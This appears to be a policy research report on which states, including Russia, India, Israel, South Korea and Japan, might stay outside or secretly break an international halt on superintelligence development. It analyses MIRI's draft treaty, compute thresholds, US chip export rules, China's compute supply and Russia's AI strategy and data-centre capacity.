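# Russia, India, Israel, South Korea and Japan as possible holdouts from a superintelligence halt

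## What a superintelligence halt would require, and why holdouts matter

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though many AI companies say they intend to. A halt is an internationally enforced stop to ASI development. It would leave today's chatbots running and still allow narrow AI, such as systems for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. A holdout is a state that refuses to join the halt, or joins and secretly breaks it.

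The United States and China lead the field by so much that no halt could work without both. Behind them is a second tier of states with their own AI models, chips or research. People most often name Russia, India, Israel, South Korea and Japan as the states that might keep building if the two leaders stopped.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a halt must cover every capable state. It treats misalignment, in which the system pursues goals nobody wanted, as the main danger. On that view, a single project anywhere is enough to create that danger, whoever runs it and however good their intentions. The paper bases parts of its proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT has 191 parties and usually gets credit for keeping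 the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. Four exceptions in half a century is a fair record for nuclear weapons, but on the paper's terms it would be a failure for a superintelligence halt, because the paper compares even one superintelligence outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Two of those four states, India and Israel, are also among the five possible holdouts in this report.

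Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence made with present methods would cause human extinction, think the holdout problem is smaller than it looks. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, just as North Korea has not fired the nuclear weapons it built. They think people who imagine a defector are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death. But experts disagree about the odds too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything, which leaves a majority below that. A halt would have to deal with any government that looked at the same evidence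 and settled on 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some might, so they want monitoring and enforcement.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. Their November 2025 draft is the most detailed proposal of its kind, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They concede that there is no political will for it yet.

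The United States and China would make up an Executive Council, which could act only when both agree and could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under it would coordinate inspections and keep the definitions current. Most of the controls apply to compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models. The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed, and stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

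| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval necessary |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, methods from an approved list only, written consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Ban |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |

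Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low on purpose, because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold. The draft would leave those models in use. Many are open-weight and can't be recalled, because anyone can download their trained parameters, so the 10^23 limit is meant to stop people from improving them much. The chip limit (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) reinforces the thresholds, since sixteen H100s would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

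Compute limits alone would become less effective over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. Article VIII therefore also restricts research on training methods that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs, on techniques for spreading a training run over scattered sites, and on better AI chips or ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

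The main instrument against states that stay out is the chip trade. Sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Even members need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to buy chip-making equipment. Sanctions back up these controls, with force as a last resort.

The terms would look demanding to South Korea or India. Any national model above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector in the data centre, and either could refuse. A government that wants sovereign AI, meaning models and infrastructure under its own control, might object to that even if it had no wish to build superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same training limits but gives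 power to a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Russia would have a permanent seat and the other four could stand for election, whereas none of the five possible holdouts has a seat at the start in MIRI's version. Scher and colleagues prefer the small council because fewer states have to agree when the rules need changing. They may be right about speed, but a small council probably makes refusal more likely among the states whose refusal would matter.

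### What the draft assumes about third states

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest actor to catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

The Chinese figure is easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The estimate of a couple of years has much thinner support. It rests on a single chart by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, which plots each country's best models over time. Scher and colleagues do not say which country they have in mind. They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so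 their estimate covers only the time a third state would need to catch up with the leaders.

The 2025 gap is only a rough guide to how quickly a holdout could catch up during a halt. The chart shows how long a country took to reach scores that others had already reached, in years when the leaders were publishing methods, releasing open-weight models and selling chips. Much of that would stop in a halt, which could slow a follower's progress considerably, but leaders who stand still are also easier to catch. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses a new measure of general capability, the Progress Index, so readers can't check the 2025 gap on the same scale.

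It is also unclear who the next closest actor is. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, a review of 2025, found frontier capabilities concentrated in the United States and China, but credited a South Korean government programme with producing several near-frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the two leaders as "far ahead of everyone else". But in June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, citing unnamed officials, that China and Japan had closed in faster than intelligence agencies expected, with much cheaper models. The officials were describing AI that could cripple governments and businesses through cyberattacks, so the report is poor evidence for a general ranking of countries. It is still a reason not to treat a couple of years as a safe minimum.

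Scher and colleagues also believe that a coalition that included both superpowers, if it took the danger seriously enough, could draw in the other potential AI developers or suppress their work until it posed no threat. They state this as a belief and do not assess each state individually. In a separate post on the holdout objection, MIRI supports this view by pointing out that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the processors, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need.

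Two of those three, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so a chip embargo on holdouts works well only if South Korea is not one of them. MIRI allows for this, claiming that outsiders could not make state-of-the-art hardware if the coalition included China, the United States "and their close allies". That coalition is larger than a bilateral deal, and the claim is weaker for any deal that does not include those allies.

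Third states might also enforce the halt. eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, proposes that middle powers form the coalition first and use trade restrictions to press all other countries, including the superpowers, to join. Under that plan, a country such as Japan or South Korea would be a founding member of the coalition.

### Three kinds of holdout

An open refuser stays outside the agreement, or leaves it, and builds AI openly. Other states know where to look, and members stop supplying it with chips. The chips it already owns keep working, though MIRI expects such stocks to dwindle as chips fail and become outdated. To discourage withdrawal, the draft requires a departing member to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, move its large clusters into approved control or disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough, since North Korea left the NPT, endured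 sanctions and kept its weapons programme.

Unlike a country that openly refuses to join, one that signs and secretly cheats can keep buying chips, because sales between members go through by default. It would then have to hide the chips it diverts. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Inspectors could demand access to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed. At the start, this would require the approval of both the United States and China, so either could protect a violator by blocking these inspections.

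A host takes in researchers and companies that want to escape the restrictions, or lets a member state quietly move banned work onto its territory. It need not run any project of its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds, so a few dozen arrivals might change what a country can do. They propose "do-not-assist" duties, under which members would have to forbid their people and firms to fund, teach, host or supply banned research. MIRI wants researchers who move abroad to continue such research to face arrest. A host would also need chips for the people it takes in, and under an embargo those would mostly be the ones already in the country.

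These categories overlap, and a state can drift from one to another. A holdout can also do harm without succeeding. MIRI describes how a halt could collapse. Members learn of an outside project and are not certain they can stop it, so those with their own computing hardware leave the agreement and join the race. The project only has to look credible to cause this. Even a non-member with no project imposes costs, because members must pay to monitor it and its companies can undercut theirs.

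### Four tests, and two thresholds of concern

How much a state would matter as a holdout depends on its compute, chip access and talent, and on its government's ambition.

Compute here means the AI chips a state could use on the day a halt began. Chip access means whether the state could get more after exports stopped, by making its own processors and memory, smuggling them, or renting them from a willing supplier. Epoch AI's open database of chip imports, which combines customs and production figures, helps in assessing both. Talent means researchers who can train a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, and who would stay to do it. David Luan, then head of an AI research lab at Amazon, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world could be trusted with the budget for one. Ambition covers what a government wants from AI and its stated position on slowing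 AI, though such statements aren't always reliable. Many governments want AI in their own language or for their own army, but very few have said they want superintelligence.

China is the standard of comparison. Its frontier labs are months behind the American ones, and it has a real but incomplete chip industry. Strength on one of the four tests does not necessarily make up for weakness on another. A state with excellent researchers but no chips may lose the researchers, and one with chips but no ambition will use them for ordinary services.

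The answer also depends on what a holdout could do. A state could easily break the draft's limits by keeping seventeen H100s in an undeclared room, or by doing a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP, which under Article II is presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence unless the Coalition Technical Body has authorised it. Building a superintelligence is far harder, though nobody knows how much harder. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that, as of 2025, about 30 models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold. None of them was superintelligent. A state could therefore flagrantly violate the agreement and still only build a model that the United States and China had surpassed years earlier.

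That margin would shrink if research continued anywhere. With methods improving threefold a year, a run at the Strict Threshold would in two years match a run that uses 9×10^24 FLOP today. And if a different approach to AI needed few chips, a small team could make progress towards superintelligence without crossing any compute limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not be robust to that.

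## The computing power a holdout would need, and how China compares

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers have mostly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a developer gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would let anyone keep undeclared, would take about five years.

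Scher and colleagues estimate roughly two years for the same sixteen chips because they assume more efficient use. Their estimate implies 10^15 useful operations a second per chip. An H100 could reach that rate if it used 8-bit numbers, which make it about twice as fast, and stayed busy half the time. Developers who managed this would cut all the times in the table below by a factor of 2.5. The table uses the slower rate and a 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip.

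| H100s | Cost of the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 29 days | 40 years |
| 20,000 | $625 million | 35 hours | 2 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 7 hours | 5 months |

The last column is the scale of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the largest estimate Epoch had published as of September 2025. No published estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, which may have used much more.

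A company or large university with $31 million of hardware could break a halt's central limit within a month. Matching the 2025 frontier would take a hundred times as many chips, running for five times as long.

Even that understates what a frontier developer uses, because the final training run is only part of the work. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that the American company Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twelve times the figure in the table's bottom row. Some of those chips served customers, which a holdout would not have to do. Others ran the experiments a developer uses to decide what to train, and a holdout would need to run those too unless it copied another developer's methods.

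A holdout might not need all its chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better methods of distributed training could let several sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. One such site could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days, and twenty would have the 100,000 chips in the bottom row of the table. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend that inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group with a narrow connection could still answer users' questions but would be nearly useless for distributed training.

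### Where the world's AI compute is

According to the October 2026 count from Epoch AI's database of chip imports, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together received about 18%. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's figures, puts it at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

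Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. The 18% outside the United States and China would be something like three million, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same period. A holdout that wanted the 20,000 chips in the third row of the table would need less than 1% of those.

Epoch AI's older data on large GPU clusters, as of May 2025, similarly placed about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, which had long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found the same for Britain, Germany and Japan, and attributed it to the dominance of large American companies. The difference between China's 15% in the cluster data and its 10% in the newer count is not evidence of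 a decline, because the cluster data cover known clusters and the newer count covers all the chips that arrived.

These figures are least reliable for secret or undeclared systems, which matter for a halt. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. H100-equivalents also measure only theoretical arithmetic speed, so they ignore differences in memory, networking and software.

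A chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it, as Pilz and colleagues noted, because companies rent out much of this hardware over the internet. It is also a poor guide to who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When compute is counted by location, chips in a data centre that Microsoft builds in India add to India's share although an American company controls them, and chips that an Israeli start-up rents in Virginia add to the American share.

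During a halt, a government that defied the coalition could seize the chips on its own soil, whoever owned them, but its researchers would lose their rented chips abroad almost at once. Counting chips by location is therefore the better starting point for estimating a holdout's computing power, though it probably overstates the capacity of states whose data centres depend on American firms for software, repairs and spare parts.

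### China's computing power

China gets its AI compute from domestic chip makers, from foreign chips bought legally or smuggled in, and from chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. A determined holdout could in principle use each of these sources, so China's experience gives some idea of how much compute they can provide.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in breach of US export controls through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. Court indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, so the lower bound is fairly solid.

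China also rents chips abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates make up about a fifth of its compute as of November 2026. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the kind that frontier training requires, the rented share is a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 3.6 million in such clusters. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third. Either estimate puts a substantial part of China's capacity on other countries' territory. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, where a cooperative Malaysian government could shut off access.

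Domestic production is the part of China's AI chip supply that would continue under an embargo. Huawei is the country's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells as Ascend. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of these chips in 2026. Half of them, 750,000, will be the Ascend 950PR, in line with a press report of Huawei's own plans. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage at which a finished model reads its prompt, which depends less on fast memory than training does. Epoch estimates Huawei's total output for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

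A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip production. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's processors are also limited, because SMIC, the Chinese firm that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch therefore doubts that SMIC will get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres this decade. Huawei's best chip has half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

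A China cut off from foreign chips could be far behind the United States in computing power and still have enough for a dangerous run. The 240,000 chips with Chinese memory equal about 120,000 H100s on paper. If Huawei could link them all, they would do a run the size of Grok 4 in about four months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has some 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion to build. At 40% use, it would need about six months for the same run, though it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2, which Musk's SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

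It is less certain that Huawei's chips can do that work. According to Epoch, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on them, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese labs trained six leading models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese firms can only rent or smuggle. So China has not yet clearly shown that it could reach the frontier on its own hardware, even though its chip industry is larger than that of any other challenger to the United States. A smaller state would probably need to have its chips before a halt began, or keep a smuggling route open.

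### How far China trails, and how far everyone else does

China's models trail American ones by much less than its hardware does. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, and other estimates are close to that. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation on a trading-news site, gives a figure of about 6.5 months from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to the compilation, the institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute, which on its own would put China about 13 months behind, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that gap through distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's embassy calls such accusations against the company Moonshot AI entirely unfounded. If the institute is right, China stays this close partly because American developers keep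 releasing better models to copy.

The gap is even smaller when measured by human preference. Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, turns those choices into a rating for each model. In March 2026, according to Stanford figures reported by Heffernan, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. People often describe the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

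Arena probably understates the difference on the hardest tasks, because both models can answer many of its questions well. Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British government assessment found Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A general score can therefore understate the lag in the skills that would most alarm a coalition.

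All these measurements compare China with the United States, so they give no lag for developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. A rough estimate for those developers has to start from compute. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training. The database may omit some projects in other countries, but it is unlikely to omit many large ones.

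The Institute for Progress figures allow a crude test of the "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues give the next actor after China. If a 16-fold compute gap means a 13-month delay, and every doubling of the gap adds the same delay, each doubling adds a little over three months. A two-year delay then corresponds to a gap of about 170 times. A developer that far behind Grok 4 would have a largest training run of about 3×10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which 1,000 H100s could complete in three months.

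So a lag of two years seems reasonable for a country whose developers work at that scale and don't copy the leaders. If distillation helped them as much as the institute thinks it helps China, they would be closer to one year behind. These estimates could be off by about a factor of two, because they extrapolate from a single comparison and the leaders have advanced since Grok 4.

Once the leaders stopped, how quickly a follower caught up would depend mostly on how many chips it had. In the table, 20,000 H100s take two years to repeat a run of Grok 4's size with current methods. On the same basis, 2,000 would take twenty years and 100,000 would take five months. Better methods would shorten these times. An estimate of "a couple of years" is therefore about right for a state with tens of thousands of chips, but too short for one with a few thousand and much too long for one that already has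 a frontier-sized cluster when the halt begins.

### Who may buy American chips

Most states would have to build that stock out of American chips, so US export policy largely determines how big it can get. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for that policy.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted the world's countries into three tiers and set licensing terms for each, covering high-end chips and the trained weights of some advanced models. Kharon, a firm that tracks sanctions and trade risk, reported that the Trump administration dropped the rule 48 hours before companies would have had to comply. The law firm Pillsbury dates the announcement to 13 May 2025. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

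The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026 and is aimed mainly at China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo. The group includes Russia as well as China, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If BIS enforces the rule, a Russian company can't escape the controls by renting a big cluster in India or the Gulf.

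The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 H100s. By the arithmetic above, that many chips can do a 10^24 FLOP run in under six weeks, so a Russian or Chinese firm could break MIRI's limit while staying below the American one. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the American rule, which is meant to stop restricted firms from getting around export controls by renting chips abroad. The limit does this reasonably well, since 750 H100s would need more than fifty years for a run like Grok 4's, but a halt would require a much lower one.

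The rule also applies after chips are sold abroad, which would be useful to a halt. If a foreign data centre later starts to serve restricted customers with American chips it already has, its operator must get permission from BIS. Washington may struggle to enforce this. ChinaTalk points to a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, as evidence that capacity reaches Chinese firms through intermediaries. It also notes an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could use to keep a large share of its rented chips.

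For direct sales, the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where buyers already needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS chose these countries because it thinks traders there are more likely to pass chips on to China. The rule adds none of the five possible holdouts, though buyers in Russia already needed licences because it is in Group D:5.

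Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli companies that design advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized" designers under the new rule. Unless BIS has already approved a company individually, the factories that make and package its chips now need a licence before they can transfer some of them. This affects Israel more as a chip designer than as a buyer, but it shows that a close ally can lose access through a technical classification.

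China's access to American chips has moved in both directions. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell it the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. But ChinaTalk reports that when ByteDance and Alibaba applied to place 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, BIS returned the applications without a decision. The third states have seen how quickly such permissions can change, so they have a reason to buy early and keep their chips at home.

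Alongside the licensing rules, the United States has built a group of supplier countries called Pax Silica, which coordinates policy on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors and AI infrastructure so that its members depend less on vulnerable supply chains. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the group's declaration at its launch in December 2025: Japan, South Korea, Israel, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Australia. India joined on 20 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, shortly after a dispute with the United States over its purchases of Russian oil. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement encouraging the development and use of AI.

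Pax Silica aims to build AI faster. It does not guarantee members the right to buy chips, since Singapore signed at the launch and was on the licence list eleven months later. But membership ties Japan, South Korea, Israel and India more closely to an American supply chain that Washington could turn against them. Russia is the only one of the five that is not a member.

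## Russia: large ambitions under sanctions and war

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which made Russia look like a natural entrant in any race for superintelligence. He took back much of that remark on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the yearly conference of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development. According to the Russian news site Pravda.ru (2026), he said that the situation had "changed dramatically", that owning the newest AI no longer guaranteed a technological lead, and that a country also had to reorganise its management, production and economy around it.

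The revision suits a country that can't lead in AI. In the same speech, reported in the state news agency Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), Putin complained that the most advanced models were getting more expensive, that their commercial success was uncertain, and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. But he called Russian models a bet that the country would keep making, and ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants for AI.

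Putin's reasons were mostly about dependence. Western suppliers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and he told the conference that Russia must never again be in a position where someone else "presses a button" and everything stops. He also said that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. According to *IN BRIEF*, TASS's list of his main statements, he proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 and adding an action plan.

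The existing strategy dates from 2019, and the government updated it in February 2024. It names the United States and China as the leading AI powers and does not present Russia as a competitor at the frontier, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The planners had therefore abandoned the 2017 ambition well before Putin did. Their goals for 2030 focus on use and self-sufficiency. They include 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,048 in 2022, and corporate spending on AI of about $11 billion a year, up from $1.5 billion.

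Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* describes the law's two categories for models with at least a billion parameters. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may contain foreign components under open licences, as long as the Russian developer controls them. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a state check that they conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law took effect on 1 September, and stricter rules on which models qualify will follow in March 2027.

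The law also makes exports a national aim. Sberbank is already courting governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI and can't afford to build it. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, conceded that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones.

Russia has made more progress with weapons than with general models. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2U drones found no parts that would let an operator control them, but the small Nvidia module on board had enough computing power to recognise and choose targets. This drone software is narrow AI, so a halt on superintelligence would not restrict it, and Russia could sign one without giving up the AI that matters most to its army now.

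### What one exaflop would mean

The best-documented AI computers in Russia are Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, which belong to Yandex, the company behind the country's main search engine. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) lists their speeds in Linpack, the test behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, as 21.53, 16.02 and 12.81 petaflops, or just over 50 in total. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second.) All three use Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. They ranked 19th, 36th and 40th in the Top500 in November 2021, but had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st by June 2026.

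Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which chips process far more slowly than the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. An A100 has a 64-bit peak of 19.5 trillion operations a second, and a machine typically reaches 60% to 80% of its peak in the test, so fifty petaflops would take 3,000 to 4,500 A100s. At 16 bits an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so Yandex's three machines together come to roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents.

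At the 40% use assumed in the last section, 1,200 H100-equivalents would reach MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 24 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 33 years. Yandex would need longer in both cases, because the three machines are independent of one another and stood in two different towns. The largest alone would need about two months to reach the threshold. Yandex also can't devote all its hardware to training. One of its executives, Valery Stromov, told Forbes that an automatic system moves servers to training in the evening, when users send fewer requests, and back to answering questions during the day.

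The government aims to raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 64-bit precision it is about 15,000, because an H100 then peaks at about 67 trillion operations a second. Public statements of the target usually leave out the precision.

The strategy's starting figure of 73 petaflops suggests that its target is measured at 64 bits. Sberbank had two supercomputers on the Top500 list of November 2021, Christofari Neo and Christofari, with about 12 and 7 petaflops. Together with Yandex's three, they come to 69 petaflops, close to the starting figure. At 16 bits, 73 petaflops would mean that all of Russia had the equivalent of 73 H100s, when Yandex alone had the equivalent of more than a thousand. Yandex's machines would also have met the 2030 target years before it was set.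 The target is therefore equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, or perhaps 20,000 or more if officials measure progress with Linpack. Officials could still make progress look greater by switching to the 16-bit figure, which chip companies prefer to advertise.

If Russia met the target and linked all 15,000 chips, it could reach the Strict Threshold in two days, but repeating Grok 4's training run would take more than two and a half years, even if the chips did nothing else. It is also unclear whether the state has budgeted for this. The national data-economy project sets aside 38 billion roubles for AI between 2025 and 2028, according to *Развитие ЦОД как вызов для энергетики стран БРИКС+* (2026), a study by Moscow's Skolkovo business school and the consultancy SBS. That is about $480 million, which would buy around 15,500 H100s at 2025 prices but leave no money to house them. Sanctioned buyers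 pay more, so Sberbank, Yandex and other companies would have to provide most of the money.

### Electricity and data centres

One comparison of data-centre capacity puts Russia at 1.8 GW, China at 30.9 GW and the United States at 50.4 GW, but these figures come from different counts. The Russian figure is the property consultancy NF Group's estimate for the start of 2026, reported in Kommersant's *ЦОД в России* (2026), and covers commercial, corporate and state data centres. The Chinese figure, from the Skolkovo study, is the capacity of installed IT equipment in 2025.

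The American figure has no clear origin and may be much too high. The International Data Center Authority, an industry body, counts 67.7 GW worldwide, with 43% of it in the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*. That would be 29 GW, less than Skolkovo's number for China, so the Authority and Skolkovo can't be using the same definition either.

Skolkovo's own figure for Russia, which is more useful for a comparison with China, is 6 GW in 2025, of which 4 GW is IT equipment and the rest is cooling and other overhead. Cryptocurrency mining, which Russia has legalised, accounts for 1.8 GW of the IT equipment (the match with NF Group's number is a coincidence). Without mining, Russia has about 2.2 GW of IT equipment, reasonably close to NF Group's estimate, and China has about fourteen times as much. Larger Russian totals also include mining, such as the 5.38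 GW that the grid operator counted on 30 September 2026, according to *В России стремительно растут мощности ЦОД* (2026). Russia's commercial data centres have about 1 GW, roughly the same as a single site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Most of this capacity runs ordinary websites, banks and storage, so none of these figures measures AI compute. Power would not stop Russia from reaching its target. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kW, so 15,000 would need around 20 MW.

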